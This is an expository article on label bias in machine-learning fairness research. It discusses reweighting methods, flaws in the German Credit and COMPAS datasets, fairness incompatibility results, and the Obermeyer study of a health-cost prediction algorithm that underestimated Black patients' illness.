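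Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, adjust the weights until the predictions are equal. Each group has a number, λ, which starts at zero so that all examples count the same. The program trains a model and compares the group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate. If the group's rate is too low, the program raises λ in proportion to the shortfall. For groups that don't overlap, it then gives the group's positive examples a weight of

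e^λ / (1 + e^λ)

and its negative examples a weight of 1 / (1 + e^λ), trains the model again, and repeats the cycle. Suppose λ reaches 0.7. Then e^λ is about 2, and the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so a positive example counts twice as much as a negative one. If 20% of the women with certain features are high earners, the odds are 1 to 4. The weights change them to 2 to 4, and the model gives these women a score of 33%.

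Jiang and Nachum grouped people in Adult by sex and by race. Their measure of unfairness, which compares each group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate, fell from 0.117 to 0.004. The error rate rose from 14.15% to 16.51%.

### Whether a fairer set of labels exists

Kamiran and Calders regard that kind of loss of accuracy as a trade-off for a fairer model. Jiang and Nachum instead assume that the true labels satisfy the fairness condition, and that someone who meant to be accurate but was biased replaced them with the recorded labels, which are as close to the true ones as that amount of bias allows. They prove that, under these assumptions, training on the recorded labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, apart from a change in how often each kind of person appears. The extra errors on the test set would then be mostly errors in its labels.

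They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose true labels are known. They changed 20% of the training labels to "2" and set the program a target of answering "2" only a tenth of the time. An ordinary model scored 88.2% against the true labels, their method scored 96.2%, and a model trained on the true labels scored 97.9%. The method clearly works when its assumption is true, but in this test they had made the assumption true themselves and supplied the correct rate.

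The 2,000 applicants from the first section show why the assumption matters. The selectors accepted all 500 qualified As but only 200 of the 500 qualified Bs. Kamiran and Calders's formula gives accepted Bs a weight of 1.75 and rejected Bs a weight of 0.81. These weights raise the share of acceptances among qualified Bs from 40% to 59%, above the cut-off of one half. The reweighted model therefore accepts exactly the qualified applicants, as the simple rule did, and its lower score on the recorded decisions comes entirely from errors in the labels.

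Suppose that 40% of a group of women in Adult who share the same features earn more than $50,000. Adult's weights raise this share to 63%, so a model that can distinguish women from men predicts that all of them earn more than $50,000. In effect, the weights move the cut-off from 50% to 28% for women and to 58% for men. The arithmetic and the recorded share of 40% are the same as for the applicants, but nobody marked these women down. The other 60% did earn less than $50,000, so the model is wrong about them.

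Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how the labels arose, because nothing in the recorded data separates them. Jiang and Nachum defend their assumption with examples such as human decision-makers with unconscious biases. The assumption suits St George's well, but not a survey in which people report their own earnings.

The method is poorly suited to estimating what a woman would have earned in a fair labour market, though that is reasonable to care about and one could call it the true label. In such a market, many women would also have had different occupations and hours, but the method leaves those features unchanged. It sets the size of the correction by requiring all groups to be equal, so it assumes how large the injustice was. It also multiplies the odds by the same factor for every woman, whether or not discrimination affected her pay. And a lender who wants to know whether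 a woman can afford a loan needs her actual income.

Kamiran and Calders more cautiously acknowledged that accuracy is a debatable goal when the labels are biased, but declined to guess which labels were wrong, because any guess would favour methods based on the same guess. They treated equal rates as a condition that law or ethics may impose, and used the unaltered labels to measure how much accuracy was lost by meeting it. This interpretation is more defensible for Adult.

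The choice of fairness condition matters even when the labels really are biased. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) analyses a model of bias in which some positive labels in one group have become negative. Under certain conditions, reweighting and requiring equal false negative rates each recover the best classifier. Demographic parity does not, nor does requiring both equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates. The simple rule in the first section did not meet that combined requirement either.

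### German Credit

German Credit is older and much smaller than Adult. It describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975, and the label records whether the borrower kept to the contract. Banks do need to predict this, but the data are poorly suited to the task.

The bank could observe repayment only by people it had lent to, so neither the training data nor a test set drawn from these loans includes refused applicants. If the bank had set stricter requirements for women than for men, the women in the file would be unusually safe borrowers, and the data could make women in general look safer than they were. Whoever compiled the file also included a far higher share of bad loans than the bank really had, 300 of the 1,000, so a model trained on it would overestimate the risk of lending to ordinary customers.

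The documentation was also wrong. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping found that the codes for several features did not mean what researchers had thought. As Fabris and colleagues describe, the codes for foreign workers were reversed, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German. That mistake doesn't affect a model's accuracy, because the model is trained on the codes, not their meanings. The error over sex is more serious. The corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), explains that single men share a code with women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from the file. Many papers had used that column to test whether models treated men and women equally, and some still did after the correction.

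A thousand loans are also too few to distinguish between methods with similar error rates. In Jiang and Nachum's tests of demographic parity on German Credit, the error rates of four methods ranged from 24.85% to 25.45%. These rates are consistent with a test set of 330 loans, in which case the worst method would have misclassified two more loans than the best.

### How researchers choose their datasets

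Fabris and colleagues examined 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found more than 200 datasets. Over 100 of these appeared only once, while Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS (a file of criminal defendants) in 81, and German Credit in 35. These three are useful because they come from actual human processes, record protected attributes, and contain groups that differ in how often the label is positive, which gives a fairness method something to correct. But researchers seem to have used them mostly because others had. Early fairness papers used German Credit in 2008 and Adult in 2009, and later researchers needed results they could compare with earlier ones. Using a familiar file also showed that they had not made up data to suit their method. Popular fairness software now includes Adult as a standard example.

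Recent work suggests that the habit of using Adult has weakened but not disappeared. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), a review of research by software engineers, found that Adult was still the most used dataset, with 48 uses, followed by German Credit with 37 and COMPAS with 30. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) tests ways of reducing bias using only Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset. Other papers have adopted the newer census data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses folktables instead of Adult, and *Where to Intervene?* (2026) uses both. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports its main results on the newer data and uses Adult, COMPAS and German Credit as a further check.

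The choice of dataset affects which fairness method appears to work. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) combined 44 datasets with different protected attributes to make 136 test cases. They ran seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression on five different splits of each case, for a total of 5,440 models. No method was consistently best, and the rankings varied considerably between cases. Often a method changed the scores by no more than 0.01. For all seven methods, the gain in fairness depended partly on how well the other features predicted the protected attribute, which is consistent with what Ceccon and colleagues found about proxies. An author who tests a new method on two or three familiar datasets could therefore get a good result by luck.

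Newer datasets still have some of Adult's problems. Ding and colleagues kept the $50,000 threshold in ACSIncome so that the dataset could replace Adult directly, although their software lets researchers change the threshold. Nearly 60% of the datasets that Simson and colleagues collected are from the United States.

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) examined 280 experiments in 142 publications and found that researchers often dropped minority groups from the data before training. Adult has five racial categories, but Jiang and Nachum, for example, defined racial groups only for Black and white people. According to *Where to Intervene?*, the widely used toolkit AIF360 supports only protected attributes with two values, so researchers who use it have to merge the smaller groups or leave them out.

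## COMPAS: arrests used as a measure of offending

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant wants to know if that person will commit another crime. COMPAS, one of the most used fairness datasets, records whether the police arrested each defendant again. Someone who reoffends without getting caught therefore has the same label as someone who doesn't reoffend. If the police catch one group's offenders more often than another's, the labels are biased.

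In a well-known dispute over COMPAS, journalists and a software company also drew opposite conclusions from the same figures. Their arithmetic was correct, but neither side had a record of who had offended.

### From an audit to a dataset

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that uses a secret formula to score a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The company that sells it, equivant (formerly Northpointe), labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Defendants answer a 137-item questionnaire after their arrest. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of those items assess a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score, although people often say that the score uses all of them.

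*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes an audit of the program by journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, so the journalists kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage. They then searched public court records up to April 2016 for new arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

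Their label was a new arrest within two years for an offence that led to a jail booking. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court hearing. The main comparison covers 7,214 people.

Northpointe built COMPAS on other data, which it has not published, so the audit had no training set and used all 7,214 people as test cases. Larson and colleagues published their file, and researchers who wanted real data with a protected attribute began to use it. They trained their own models on one part, with features such as age and earlier arrests, and tested them on the rest. The results describe these new models, not COMPAS. Fabris and colleagues report that, according to Northpointe, the file lacks several of the risk factors that COMPAS uses.

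### Two findings from the same counts

Larson and colleagues treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1–4, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Score 5–10, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Score 1–4, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Score 5–10, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
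| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| New arrests among those scoring 5–10 | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have scored 5 or more. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have scored 4 or less. The difference remained when only scores of 8 or more counted as a prediction of reoffending, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

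Northpointe replied that the scores meant the same for both groups, and pointed to figures like those in the last row. About 60% of defendants who scored 5 or more had a new arrest, whether they were Black or white. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) calls this property predictive parity and finds that the scores were also roughly calibrated. But among defendants who scored 4 or less, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest.

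Northpointe called the difference in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica answered that the program had put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk group, although only 51% were arrested again. For white defendants, 35% were put in the higher-risk group and 39% were arrested again.

The two sides were answering different questions. A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely people with that score are to reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely they are to get a high score.

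Larson and colleagues also adjusted for age, sex, earlier crimes, the type of charge and later arrests, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to score 5 or more. This result is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because they could adjust only for the factors recorded in the file. As in the admissions experiment, a missing factor that differs between groups can look like an effect of the group itself.

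### Why both findings can be true

Suppose a score has only two values, and that in each of two groups, 60% of people with a high score and 30% of people with a low score are arrested again. The score then means the same thing in both groups, which differ only in how many people have each score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 600 | 300 |
| High score and new arrest | 360 | 180 |
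| Low score | 400 | 700 |
| Low score and new arrest | 120 | 210 |
| New arrests in the whole group | 48% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 240 of 520 (46%) | 120 of 610 (20%) |
| False negative rate | 120 of 480 (25%) | 210 of 390 (54%) |

This score's error rates are close to the real ones in Broward County, although it is perfectly calibrated. Group A has more high scores, so more of its members who stay out of trouble have a high score.

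Chouldechova shows that this is unavoidable. Write p for the share of a group with a new arrest, and V for the share of high scorers with a new arrest. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. High scorers with a new arrest make up p(1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − V)/V high scorers without a new arrest. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group without a new arrest, gives the false positive rate:

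FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same V and the same FNR but a different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless there are no false positives. In the published file, p is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If both groups had the V of 61% and FNR of 37% found for all defendants together, their false positive rates would be 42% and 26%.

A court could insist on equal error rates instead, but then a high score would mean a different chance of a new arrest for each group. Among defendants with high scores, about 67% of Black defendants and 56% of white defendants would have a new arrest if both groups had a false positive rate of 32% and a false negative rate of 37%. Chouldechova cites Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved a similar conflict for scores without a cut-off. A calibrated score cannot have the same average for reoffenders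 in both groups and also the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups.

The mathematics does not determine which property to give up. Chouldechova argues that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that the effects depend on how a court uses the score. If the court imposes a fixed extra penalty on everyone with a high score, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. For example, if a high score meant 30 more days in jail, then among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants would on average spend 0.214 × 30 = 6.4 days longer in jail than white defendants. The argument changes if a high score leads to help, such as a place in a treatment programme.

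### A processing error in the published file

The recorded rates of 51% and 39% are themselves too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates on which the county assessed the defendants. The court records ended in April 2016, so only people assessed before April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. The journalists correctly dropped people assessed later who had no new arrest, but they kept the 998 who had one, which inflated the rates.

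Removing those 998 people lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The effect on other statistics varies.

| | Published file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years, everyone | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| New arrest within two years, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| New arrest within two years, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| New arrests among those scoring 5–10 | 61% | 52% |
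| No new arrest among those scoring 1–4 | 69% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 65.8% |

The false positive rate does not change, because it depends only on people with no new arrest, and the error did not affect them. The false negative rate barely changes, because the extra people had nearly the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders. The journalists' main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's reply becomes slightly weaker. The share of high scorers with a new arrest is now 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants, a gap of about six points instead of four.

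The error does more harm when researchers train models on the file. A model trained on it will predict too many new arrests, and a test set drawn from the same file will not reveal the mistake because it has the same inflated rate. Everyone in the file with an assessment date after 1 April 2014 is also a reoffender, so a model that used the date as a feature could classify those 998 people perfectly. Barenstein points out that Northpointe and other critics of the audit had reused the file without noticing the problem.

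### What an arrest records

Correcting the dates makes the file a better record of arrests, but a new arrest depends on policing as well as on conduct. The person has to commit an offence, or appear to, and the police have to find out and act. In the notation of the first section, Y is 1 for a person who reoffends. The label bias B is −1 for someone who reoffends without being arrested, and 1 for someone the police arrest by mistake.

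Drug crime is the clearest example of policing that differs by race. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Low-level offences like these account for most arrests. More generally, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of police decisions which consistently found that officers were more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones.

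The features have the same problem as the label. A record of earlier arrests also reflects where the police were looking for crime, so a model can use the results of past policing to predict later arrests.

Predictions can also shape the data used to train later models. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but officers have recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other because they patrolled the first more. If a program sends all new patrols to the first district, officers will find more offences there and none in the other, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction. Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated a predictive-policing program using drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It repeatedly sent patrols to neighbourhoods where the police had already recorded many drug offences, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread.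 Ensign and colleagues (2018) showed mathematically that if a program learns only from offences that patrols discover, it can end up sending almost all patrols to one district, even if that district's crime rate is only slightly higher. Their correction gives less weight to discoveries in places where the program already sends many patrols. A test set taken from the new records would not reveal this bias, because the same patrols produced those records.

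### How many hidden reoffenders would change the result

Nobody knows how many people in the Broward County file reoffended without being arrested. Fogliato and colleagues therefore used a sensitivity analysis, which works out what would follow from each possible number without estimating the true one.

They assumed for simplicity that the police arrest nobody by mistake and that every Black defendant who reoffends is arrested again, though they admit that both assumptions are implausible. Under these assumptions, only white defendants can be hidden reoffenders, people who committed a new offence but were not arrested for it. The parameter α is the share of white defendants who are hidden reoffenders. In effect, α measures how much more reoffending goes unrecorded among white defendants than among Black defendants. The method also works without the second assumption.

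The effect of α depends on the hidden reoffenders' scores. A hidden reoffender with a high score is counted as a false positive in the arrest data, although the prediction was right. One with a low score is counted as a correct prediction but is a false negative. Since these scores cannot be determined from the data, each value of α gives a range of possible error rates.

Divide the white defendants into four shares. Let h be the share with a high score and no new arrest, l the share with a low score and no new arrest, m the share with a low score and a new arrest, and t the share with a high score and a new arrest. Then

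(h − α)/(h + l − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ h/(h + l − α)

m/(m + t + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (m + α)/(m + t + α)

t/(h + t) ≤ true share of reoffenders among high scorers ≤ (t + α)/(h + t)

The two error rates are at their lower limits if all the hidden reoffenders had high scores, and at their upper limits if they all had low scores. The reverse is true of the share in the last line.

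Fogliato and colleagues paid particular attention to α = 0.12, the value at which white defendants would reoffend as often as Black defendants (39% plus 12% is 51%). In the published file, about 294 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest would then be hidden reoffenders. The table gives the resulting rates for white defendants, calculated from the published counts, with Black defendants in the last row for comparison.

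| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Reoffenders among high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, no hidden reoffenders | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White, 294 hidden, all with low scores | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| White, 294 hidden, 40% with high scores | 19% | 51% | 73% |
| White, 294 hidden, all with high scores | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| Black | 45% | 28% | 63% |

Here, even when the groups reoffend equally, white defendants have a much lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate, whatever the hidden reoffenders' scores. Many people had read the incompatibility result to mean that such gaps came from different rates of reoffending and would disappear if those rates were equal.

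Among white defendants, 23% of those without a new arrest and 52% of those with one had high scores. Both gaps widen if the share of high scorers among the hidden reoffenders is between these figures. Outside that range, one gap widens and the other narrows. The share is probably within the range, because hidden reoffenders committed new offences, like the second group, but were not arrested, like the first. Equal reoffending would therefore usually widen both gaps.

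Equal reoffending rates would also undermine Northpointe's reply, because a high score would then be a stronger sign of reoffending for a white defendant than for a Black one, unless nearly all the hidden reoffenders had low scores. Far fewer hidden reoffenders could still upset calibration. COMPAS passed a standard statistical test of calibration against arrests, but Fogliato and colleagues found that 20 hidden reoffenders, all with a score of 8, would have made it fail. When they limited hidden reoffenders to about a tenth of the recorded number at each score, 30 were enough. These are worst cases, because the researchers placed the hidden reoffenders where they would most affect the test.

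Offences that don't lead to arrest can also make a fair score look biased. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. The overestimate would disappear if about 7% of white reoffenders had avoided arrest. Lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest data might therefore make the scores less accurate as predictions of reoffending, and would increase the difference between the groups' scores.

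The method finds the smallest amount of unrecorded offending that would overturn a finding, but it doesn't estimate how much unrecorded offending there is. With α at 0.12, COMPAS's AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84. Narrowing that range would require outside evidence about who avoids arrest.

### Arrests for violent crime

Some researchers think that arrests for violent crime are a nearly unbiased measure of violent offending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) summarises three reasons. The racial make-up of violent offenders, as reported by victims, roughly matches that of the people arrested. Several studies of crimes known to the police found that Black offenders were less likely than white offenders to be arrested. Police officers also have less freedom to ignore a violent crime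 than a minor one.

To test this, they examined about 3.5 million police reports of violent crimes in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Each involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The table shows the percentage of reported crimes that led to an arrest.

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
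| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For assault and robbery, arrests miss a larger share of Black offenders than of white offenders, the opposite of the pattern for drug crime. A sensitivity analysis would therefore need to consider first the Black defendants who reoffended without being arrested.

Much of the difference comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in Nashville, and within each city the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's cases with a Black offender and 5% of those with a white offender, so the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders was 20 points lower. A model trained on Tennessee arrests, with place of residence as an input, could rate someone in Memphis as about half as likely to commit an assault as an equally violent person in Nashville.

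Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the low arrest rates in areas with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving crimes with Black victims, or residents with good reason to distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The reports contain too little information about whether witnesses cooperated to determine which explanation is correct.

They also do not isolate the effect of an offender's race. After the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of the crime, the size and sometimes the direction of the estimated effect depended on which cases they included. The researchers also describe Lantz and Wenger's study of similar police data, which found that Black offenders were less likely to be arrested overall, but slightly more likely when Black and white people had committed a crime together. That comparison is better evidence about how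 officers treat individuals because both offenders committed the same crime and faced the same police force, but such crimes may not be typical.

Arrests for violent crimes are therefore probably a better label than all arrests if the concern is bias against Black defendants, but they are still a poor record of offending. Only about a quarter of the reported rapes led to an arrest, so a model trained on arrests would greatly underestimate how often sex offenders reoffend. The reports also leave out crimes nobody told the police about, and Florida is not among the 16 states.

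The dispute over COMPAS extends to predictions of violent arrests. Larson and colleagues found that its separate violence score had false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. Violent arrests were rare, and only about 20% of the people the score marked as higher risk were arrested for a violent offense within two years. A developer who chooses violent arrests as a more meaningful label therefore has fewer positive cases to train a model on.

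### The case against COMPAS as a benchmark

Bao and colleagues (2021) advise researchers not to use COMPAS to demonstrate new fairness methods. According to Fabris and colleagues, Bao's group worries mainly that people who study the data without its context may reach misleading conclusions, which could then enter the debate about criminal justice. Bao's group also objects to the dataset's racial categories, which treat Hispanic as a race.

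Fabris and colleagues also object that the file does not clearly show whether a defendant was in jail or free before trial, which matters to anyone studying how release decisions affect reoffending. They add that researchers have to clean the data themselves, with no agreed procedure beyond the journalists' own, so results from different papers can be hard to compare.

Because the labels in this file record arrests, a fairness method that gives Black and white defendants the same false negative rate equalises only errors in predicting arrests. If arrests miss more reoffenders in one group, the error rates for actual reoffending may still differ widely.

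A researcher who only wants to show that an algorithm can equalise two numbers could use the file without being misled, but simulated data would work equally well, and Bao and colleagues recommend well-designed simulations. In a simulation, as in the admissions experiment, the researcher knows the true outcomes and can check whether a method that looks fair on the recorded labels is also fair on the true ones. Researchers usually choose COMPAS because it is realistic, but its labels are least reliable for the questions where realism matters.

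### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Critics of fairness constraints often argue that the constraints make predictions less accurate, so that courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this effect is overstated because researchers measure accuracy on arrests. If arrests are biased, a fairer model's predictions may differ from them partly in cases where they misrepresent offending, and some of the apparent loss of accuracy would not be real.

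A constraint can improve predictions of the target, as the example with 2,000 applicants showed, but only if it changes the predictions that need correcting. The evidence from COMPAS that a constraint does this is less convincing.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai first argue that ordinary models make the bias in their training data worse. In the data they used, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label, and a logistic regression trained on those data was 2.66 times as likely to give them one. However, the labels were COMPAS's own scores, not later arrests. The test shows that a model imitating COMPAS exaggerated the differences in its scores, which is little evidence about models that learn from arrests. This can happen even when the labels are unbiased, because a model that predicts the more common label for each kind of person can turn a moderate difference into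 a large one.

Their second test does use arrests. They compared an ordinary model with one that met demographic parity, using data on 1,244 people from a corrected version of the Broward County dataset. The table rearranges their counts and adds a rule that rates everyone as low risk.

| | Black defendants (621) | Other defendants (623) |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 262 | 179 |
| High risk according to the ordinary model | 218 | 82 |
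| High risk according to the parity model | 14 | 9 |
| Accuracy of the ordinary model | 72.6% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy of the parity model | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| Accuracy of rating everyone low risk | 57.8% | 71.3% |

The parity model treats the groups equally by rating almost everyone as low risk. It gives a low rating to 250 of the 262 Black defendants with a new arrest and 171 of the 179 without one, so it is barely more accurate than rating everyone as low risk.

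If some people with no new arrest did reoffend, the ordinary model's lead would probably grow, because it gave some of them a high rating, while a model that rates nearly everyone as low risk is wrong about them too. The lead would shrink if many of the arrests were mistakes or were for things that courts should ignore. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai do argue that courts should care about violent crime, which most arrests do not involve. Scoring both models against violent arrests would have tested that argument more directly.

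They also tested a different constraint, designed to give the groups more equal error rates, and it supports their conclusion better. Even with arrests as the label, it reduced accuracy only slightly. The constrained model's predictions of arrest were correct for 74.2% of Black defendants, compared with 74.6% for the ordinary model in that test, and for 77.5% of the other defendants, compared with 78.5%. The gap in false positive rates between the groups fell from 17 percentage points to 5.

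But accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, and the mix of errors changed a great deal. The number of people rated high-risk who had no new arrest fell from 141 to 39, while the number rated low-risk who had one rose from 151 to 261. Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Even at 2.6, the weighted total of errors rises by about a third. Someone who thinks that jailing a harmless person is the worse mistake would prefer the constrained model, and a different cut-off might give a better balance under either view.

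## Health-care costs used as a measure of illness

The COMPAS file records arrests but not offences, so researchers could only work out the consequences of different assumptions about the gap between them. In American health care, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could measure such a gap directly in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They studied a commercial program that predicted how much patients' care would cost, which hospitals used to find the patients with the greatest need for care. Because they had the bills and medical records of the same people, they could compare cost, the proxy label, with a better measure of need, the target, and train new models on other labels.

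### The care programme and its score

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complex needs. To prevent crises that put these patients in hospital, dedicated nurses coordinate their care and primary care doctors set aside extra appointments for them. Places in these programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide whom to consider. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

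The program in the study used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the total cost of their care in the next. Its features included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment in the care programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their doctors and asked whether the programme would help.

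The main sample consists of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Many appear in more than one year, so there are about 100,000 yearly records. Unlike the researchers who studied pymetrics, Obermeyer and colleagues knew the program's features, label and scores, and could see what happened to the patients afterwards.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

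The main measure of health was the number of chronic conditions active in the year the program was predicting. The table compares Black and white patients with the same scores.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care, at the median score | $4,995 | $5,147 |
| Cost of care, in the top 5% of scores | $34,059 | $35,541 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 3.8 | 4.8 |

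The score was close to calibrated for cost, since care for Black patients cost only 3–4% more than care for white patients with the same score. But it was badly calibrated for health, with Black patients at the cut-off for automatic enrolment having 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients.

Laboratory results and vital signs also showed the difference, so it did not come only from how many diagnoses doctors had recorded. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier studies, the difference in blood pressure alone would correspond to a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the difference in blood sugar to a 30% difference.

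Black patients were much sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions compared with 1.20, but an analyst who had only the scores and the costs would have found nothing wrong. Black patients had a slightly higher average score, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th for white patients. They made up about 12% of the records but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients qualified automatically. The program therefore favoured Black patients when judged by demographic parity.

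To estimate how many Black patients the program had passed over, the researchers compared white patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it. They swapped the two whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and stopped when the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That is probably more than a real program could achieve. The swaps relied on illnesses from the year being predicted, which nobody would know in advance. They also brought in only Black patients, although some white patients below the cut-off were probably sicker than people above it.

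### How unequal access produces the gap

Suppose a year of care costs $2,500 per illness for white patients and $2,000 per illness for Black patients, because Black patients get less treatment. Care for a white patient with four illnesses and care for a Black patient with five will each cost $10,000, so a perfect predictor of cost gives both patients the same score.

In the hospital's data, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was still $1,144. In the notation of the first section, this is a label bias B that is lower for Black patients. The program could reproduce this bias without using race because past costs were among its features, and a patient who gets little care one year tends to get little the next.

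Black patients also had lower costs than white patients for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Although they had more illness to treat, they averaged 4.3 outpatient doctor visits a year, compared with 4.9 for white patients. These differences suggest that Black patients tended to be treated late.

The hospital's data do not show why. Drawing on other research, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes health care harder to use, even for people with insurance, because they may lack transport, time off work or child care. Some causes may involve race more directly, including discrimination by doctors and a historically grounded distrust of medicine. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black primary care doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered than those assigned to a white doctor.

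### Whether doctors corrected the score

The hospital asked doctors about every patient who scored above the 55th percentile, so the doctors might have noticed that some of their sickest patients had modest scores. To check, the researchers compared the people who enrolled, 1.3% of the records, with groups of the same size chosen by other rules.

| How patients are chosen | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
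|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| At random among people with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among people with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate the correction, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also imperfect, since actual enrolment depended on things the simulated rules ignored, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. But the third row shows that a much larger correction was possible, because a rule based on predicted health would have raised the Black share by more than eight points without changing how many people enrolled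 at each score.

### Three labels compared

Developers had reasons to predict cost. The programmes exist partly to save money, and sicker people cost more on average. Cost is also convenient because, as Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, it is already in many datasets and needs no cleaning. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used programs of this kind, it scored them on how well they predicted cost, so a developer who chose a different label would have looked worse.

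To see how the choice of label affects a model, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on a random two-thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. None of the models used race as an input.

The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

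| Label used in training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

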